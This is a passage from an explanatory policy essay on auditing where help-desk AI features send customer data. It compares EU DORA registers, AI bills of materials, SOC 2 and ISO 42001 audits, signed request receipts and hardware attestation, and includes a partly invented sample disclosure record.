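*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's tables, which give each supplier a rank. The company that signed the contract with the bank is rank 1, its subcontractors are rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's row also identifies the company it works for. If a bank recorded every company behind its ticket summaries, the help-desk vendor would be rank 1, OpenAI rank 2, and TaskUs, which moderates flagged content for OpenAI, rank 3.

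The bank could probably leave OpenAI and TaskUs out of its register. It has to record subcontractors only if they underpin a service that supports a "critical or important" function and their failure would impair the service's security or continuity. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) justifies asking for less detail about other services as proportionate. A bank could manage for a week without ticket summaries, and it would be even less likely to notice if TaskUs stopped work, though TaskUs's moderators may read customers' messages. Testing for disruption makes sense for financial stability, but a privacy register would need to include every company that can read the data.

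The tables also lack columns that matter for AI. A bank records whether a supplier stores data, in which countries, and how sensitive the data is (low, medium or high). It doesn't have to record how long the supplier keeps prompts, whether anyone trains models on them or whether people read them. Firms may add their own information, so a regulator could extend the register without designing a new one.

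A shared format lets supervisors compare many firms' answers. National authorities pass the registers to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities every year. ESMA's *ESAs announce timeline to collect information* describes the rules on quality checks and confidentiality for these transfers. The three EU authorities used the registers to choose the first technology companies for direct EU oversight, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They chose 19, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* notes.

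The same comparison could reveal missing names. If 40 banks listed Google beneath a vendor and one bank didn't, a supervisor would have reason to ask why. But banks get their information about subcontractors mostly from the vendor. If the vendor hid a second model provider from all 41 banks, every register would omit it, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission. This is the most serious weakness of a register, and a more detailed form wouldn't fix it.

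Registers also take time to maintain. A bank must review its entries regularly, correct errors and get standard identification codes for its suppliers. This work may be reasonable for a bank but would be excessive for a bakery with a booking app. Because the registers are confidential, a bank's customer can't look up which companies received the text of a complaint they sent to the bank.

### Bills of materials for software and AI

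A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, like the ingredients list on food. Organisations use SBOMs mainly for security. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain that component.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of government cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary guidance listing what an SBOM for an AI system should contain.

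Two of the items would help with AI features. "System data flow" describes how data moves between the parts of a system, including the outside APIs it uses. "System data usage" can link to documentation about whether a company uses the data to improve the model, what the APIs log and whether the company derives metadata from user input. Slack and Atlassian customers had trouble getting clear answers to these questions. But a vendor could satisfy the second item by linking to a page as vague as its current privacy policy. The guidance also has no item for how long prompts are kept or who can read them.

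An SBOM is easier to check for installed software than for a cloud service. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from other countries, notes that organisations can use analysis tools to find components missing from a list. These tools need a copy of the program, which a customer of a cloud help-desk service doesn't have. The vendor may not have a copy of the model either. The G7 guidance includes a model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its file, but a vendor that calls OpenAI's API would have to write "unknown".

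CISA acknowledges that a digital signature on an SBOM shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it, but not that the list is accurate. It also warns that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for each version could overwhelm both issuers and recipients. Zendesk can deploy a new model in under a day, so a monthly list of models could miss one that the company tried for a week.

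CISA's most useful idea for AI features is that when information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. A subprocessor list with no AI company on it can currently mean several things, which made DataGrail's survey hard to interpret. If vendors had to write "none", "unknown" or "withheld", customers would know what to ask next, and vendors would find a false "none" much harder to excuse than a blank.

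### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 cover

An independent auditor can inspect systems that customers never see. Software vendors often offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A help-desk vendor can have a security-only report without anyone having checked whether it deletes prompts on time.

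Most importantly for AI features, a vendor's SOC examination often doesn't cover the model provider. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the "carve-out" method excludes a supplier's services from the examination, though the vendor must still describe those services and the controls it expects the supplier to have. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor also examines the supplier, but Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* describes this method as "not commonly used".

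A vendor's clean SOC 2 report may therefore provide no evidence that OpenAI deletes prompts after 30 days. The audit firm Schellman advises vendors that use the carve-out method to check whether the supplier has its own report, whether that report notes any failures, and whether they are doing the tasks the supplier leaves to its customers. A shop could ask to see both reports, though companies usually share them only under a confidentiality agreement.

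ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks whether the organisation has working procedures for tasks such as assessing risks, assigning responsibility and dealing with suppliers. This check can reveal that nobody is in charge of approving new model providers. But the certificate applies to the management system, not to a particular feature's data flows. A vendor could in principle be certified while sending tickets to three providers that keep them for a year, as long as it had assessed and approved the arrangement.

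Unlike app reviewers and academic researchers, an auditor could compare the destinations of a month of outgoing connections from the vendor's servers with the subprocessor list. The vendor would need to explain any connection to an unlisted model provider. A SOC 2 audit could include this test, but doesn't necessarily do so.

The vendor normally pays for the audit and chooses the firm and the scope, so it has some control over which questions the auditor asks. The report also goes out of date. If the audit period ends on September 30 and the vendor adds a provider on October 1, someone reading the report in November may be reassured even though it does not cover the new provider.

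For suppliers that support critical functions, DORA's register requires a bank to enter the date of the last audit by its own staff, a group of the supplier's clients or an outside firm the bank appointed. Certificates and the supplier's own internal audit reports don't count. If no such audit has ever been done, the bank enters December 31, 9999.

Smaller customers could also share the cost of an audit. A full SOC 2 audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If 200 shops each paid €150, they would have €30,000 to hire their own auditor, who would test the connections to model providers first. The vendor would have to agree to give the auditor access, which the group could demand more easily than a single shop.

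### Logs and receipts for each request

A vendor could give the customer a log entry for every AI request, with the time, the ticket number, the model provider, the model and the amount of text. The customer could test the log by creating a dummy ticket, clicking "summarise" and looking for the entry. This would catch a careless vendor, but not a dishonest one that logged the request to OpenAI accurately and omitted a second copy sent to another company.

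For each request, the model provider could sign a receipt containing its name, the time and a hash of the prompt. The vendor would pass the receipt on to the customer but couldn't forge the signature. If the vendor logged a 500-word prompt but had sent 3,680 words, the hash on the receipt wouldn't match the hash of the logged prompt.

Suppose a shop's log lists 1,000 summaries in November and the shop has 1,000 matching receipts from OpenAI. The receipts are good evidence that OpenAI received those prompts, but they can't show whether the vendor also sent any to another company, such as Google. To find out, someone would have to inspect the vendor's outgoing traffic.

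Some vendors let customers connect their own accounts with a model provider. The provider then reports usage directly to the customer, which provides much of the benefit of receipts without requiring a new system. But the customer has to manage another contract, and the vendor could still send a copy of the data elsewhere.

Detailed logs create more data to protect. A log of full prompts is another copy of the tickets, and it might outlast the provider's copy. The vendor could instead store a hash of each prompt with a reference to the ticket, and rebuild the prompt only when somebody wants to check it. The check works only if the ticket and the template haven't changed, so the vendor would have to keep old versions of both or accept that some checks will fail. Keeping a few dummy tickets for testing would avoid most of this problem.

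### Proving what code ran

Receipts can't show what the model provider did with a prompt after receiving it. Confidential computing can provide some evidence about this. It uses processors that keep a program and its data in a protected area of memory, which the server's operator normally can't read. A check called attestation lets someone outside confirm which program is running there:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
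2. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The sender's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published program that outsiders have reviewed.
4. If they match, the sender encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can read it.

If reviewers have confirmed that the program returns an answer and stores nothing, outsiders have much stronger evidence than a contract for zero data retention provides. The provider would have to load a different program to keep the prompts, and the hash would change. Apple built Private Cloud Compute, the servers it announced in 2024 for its own AI features, around a similar check. The model's parameters can remain secret, because reviewers only need to know what the surrounding program does with the data.

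Attestation is less helpful when data passes through a vendor on its way from the customer to the provider. The help desk's server has to read the ticket to build the prompt, so it has a copy before the protected program receives anything. It could log that copy or send it to a second provider. To close this gap, the vendor would also have to run its own server software in protected memory and publish the parts that handle tickets. The arrangement is far easier for Apple because it controls the phone, the operating system and the servers.

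Many of a provider's promises also concern people rather than code. Attestation could confirm that a program stores prompts for 30 days and lets approved reviewers decrypt them after a safety flag. It couldn't show whether a reviewer had a good reason to open a particular conversation, or whether the company would fight a court order or give notice before changing its terms.

The provider has to buy suitable hardware, publish code and have someone review each new version. Without that review, a matching hash only proves that the provider ran a program nobody had reviewed. Most customers would never check a hash themselves, so they would depend on researchers to do it.

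The best technical objection to attestation is that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors with protected memory, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. The company that operates the data centre has the easiest physical access, and it may be the company the customer wants to check. This weakness matters most if the provider is determined to cheat. Attestation is still a big improvement against a curious employee or a badly configured log, because tampering with hardware is much harder than changing a setting.

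### A sample record for one ticket summary

The record below describes what happens when a support worker clicks "summarise" in a fictional help-desk product. The entries on OpenAI's retention, training and review follow its standard API terms. The vendor, its 90-day log, the version date and OpenAI's region are invented.

```json
{
  "feature": "ticket summary",
  "version_date": "2026-12-01",
  "vendor_log_retention": "90 days",
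  "recipients": [
    {
      "name": "OpenAI",
      "role": "subprocessor",
      "hired_by": "help-desk vendor",
      "data_classes": ["public ticket comments"],
      "purpose": "write a summary for the support worker",
      "region": "United States",
      "retention": "30 days",
      "retention_exceptions": ["law requires longer storage"],
      "training": "none",
      "human_review": "flagged samples"
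    },
    {
      "name": "TaskUs",
      "role": "subprocessor",
      "hired_by": "OpenAI",
      "data_classes": ["flagged samples of prompts and answers"],
      "purpose": "check for policy violations",
      "region": "Philippines",
      "retention": "until the review ends",
      "retention_exceptions": "unknown",
      "training": "none",
      "human_review": "yes"
    }
  ]
}
```

A complete record would also include Accenture, which does similar moderation work for OpenAI, and any gateway operator. The shop could see that moderators in the Philippines may read some of its tickets without looking up OpenAI's own list. The "unknown" entry follows CISA's advice and gives the shop a specific question to ask.

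The table shows which fields an outsider could verify.

| Field | How to check it | Verifiable or only asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Provider's receipts; inspection of outgoing traffic | Receipts verify the names listed, but only an inspection can find missing ones |
| Role and "hired by" | Contracts between the companies | Verifiable by an auditor or regulator |
| Data classes | Dummy ticket compared with the log and the receipt | Verifiable for the requests tested |
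| Purpose | Contract | Asserted |
| Region | Cloud settings and server addresses | Partly verifiable by an auditor |
| Retention | Attested code, or an auditor's search for expired prompts | Asserted without one of these |
| Retention exceptions | Contract | The wording is verifiable, but whether an exception has applied is asserted |
| Training | Attested code that stores nothing; otherwise the contract | Asserted in most cases |
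| Human review | Records of who opened which conversations | Asserted unless an auditor sees the records |
| Version date | Dated copy held by someone else | Verifiable |

Customers tend to worry most about training and retention, which are among the hardest fields to verify. A field that the vendor only asserts still has some value, because a vendor that writes "training: none" has made a clear statement that a customer can put in a contract and a regulator can use as evidence.

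Machine-readable records would also make some false answers easy to find. If model providers published their own, software could compare them with the vendors'. Suppose a vendor that uses Anthropic's API writes "retention: 30 days, exceptions: none", but Anthropic's record gives two years for flagged text. A program could report the contradiction the same day, without access to either company's servers. It would miss a false statement that both companies made, but it would catch vendors that copied a provider's terms and didn't update them, which is probably how many errors arise.

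Version dates matter because companies often revise their pages in place, as Microsoft has with its Copilot documentation. Outsiders already track some changes. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025) summarises Apple's new sharing rules for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. A similar archive could save each record when the vendor publishes it, so the vendor couldn't later claim a provider had always been on the list.

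### Secrecy, security, notice fatigue and small vendors

Such a record would show rivals which model a product uses, and perhaps how the vendor divides work between several models, so vendors may object that it reveals trade secrets. But it doesn't need to contain the prompt template, the prices or the model's parameters, which are usually more valuable. Zendesk already publishes the names of seven generative AI companies. A vendor with a good reason to hide a detail can mark the field as withheld and show the answer to an auditor. It shouldn't be able to withhold the recipient's name from its own customers, since European regulators already expect customers to have it.

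A stronger objection is that a public map of every supplier would help attackers choose targets, and the Salesloft theft showed how much one well-connected supplier can expose. But a supplier's customers also need to know quickly when a breach affects them. Vendors could publish recipients' names and retention periods, as many partly do already, and give details of access tokens and network addresses only to customers and auditors. DORA's registers are confidential partly because such details are sensitive, but the same confidentiality here would hide too much from people whose messages are stored in a help desk system.

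More disclosure can also mean more notices that nobody reads. If a support worker summarises 40 tickets a day for 220 days, a permission screen for each one would interrupt her 8,800 times a year. She would soon click "Allow" without looking. It would be better to ask once for each combination of recipient and purpose, and again if something important changes.

The customer's administrator could set rules for the records, such as an alert when a recipient is new, retention exceeds 30 days or the training entry is anything but "none". A company with 30 products might then get a few alerts a month instead of dozens of emails about minor changes. Such alerts would have helped with Copilot's changing defaults if Microsoft had recorded each new setting. A shopper who emails the help desk wouldn't get the alerts, and would need a short notice on the contact page that names the AI companies and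 links to the full record.

Small vendors could write the record with fairly little work. If a vendor uses one provider for one feature, an engineer who knows the code could probably fill in the form in an afternoon. The provider could publish its part of the chain once, and thousands of vendors could link to it instead of copying the details. CISA already allows lists of software components to link to other lists.

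Regulators could require the basic record from every vendor. Audits and attestation are more expensive, and a company with five employees may be unable to afford either. Still, it would make more sense to base the duty to have an audit on the type of data and the number of people affected than on the vendor's size, which is a poor guide to how much harm a leak could cause. A two-person company that makes a therapy journal may hold far more sensitive text than a large company that makes a seating planner. Small vendors could be allowed to rely on an audit that their model provider has already paid for, so the therapy journal's maker would need an auditor only for its own servers.
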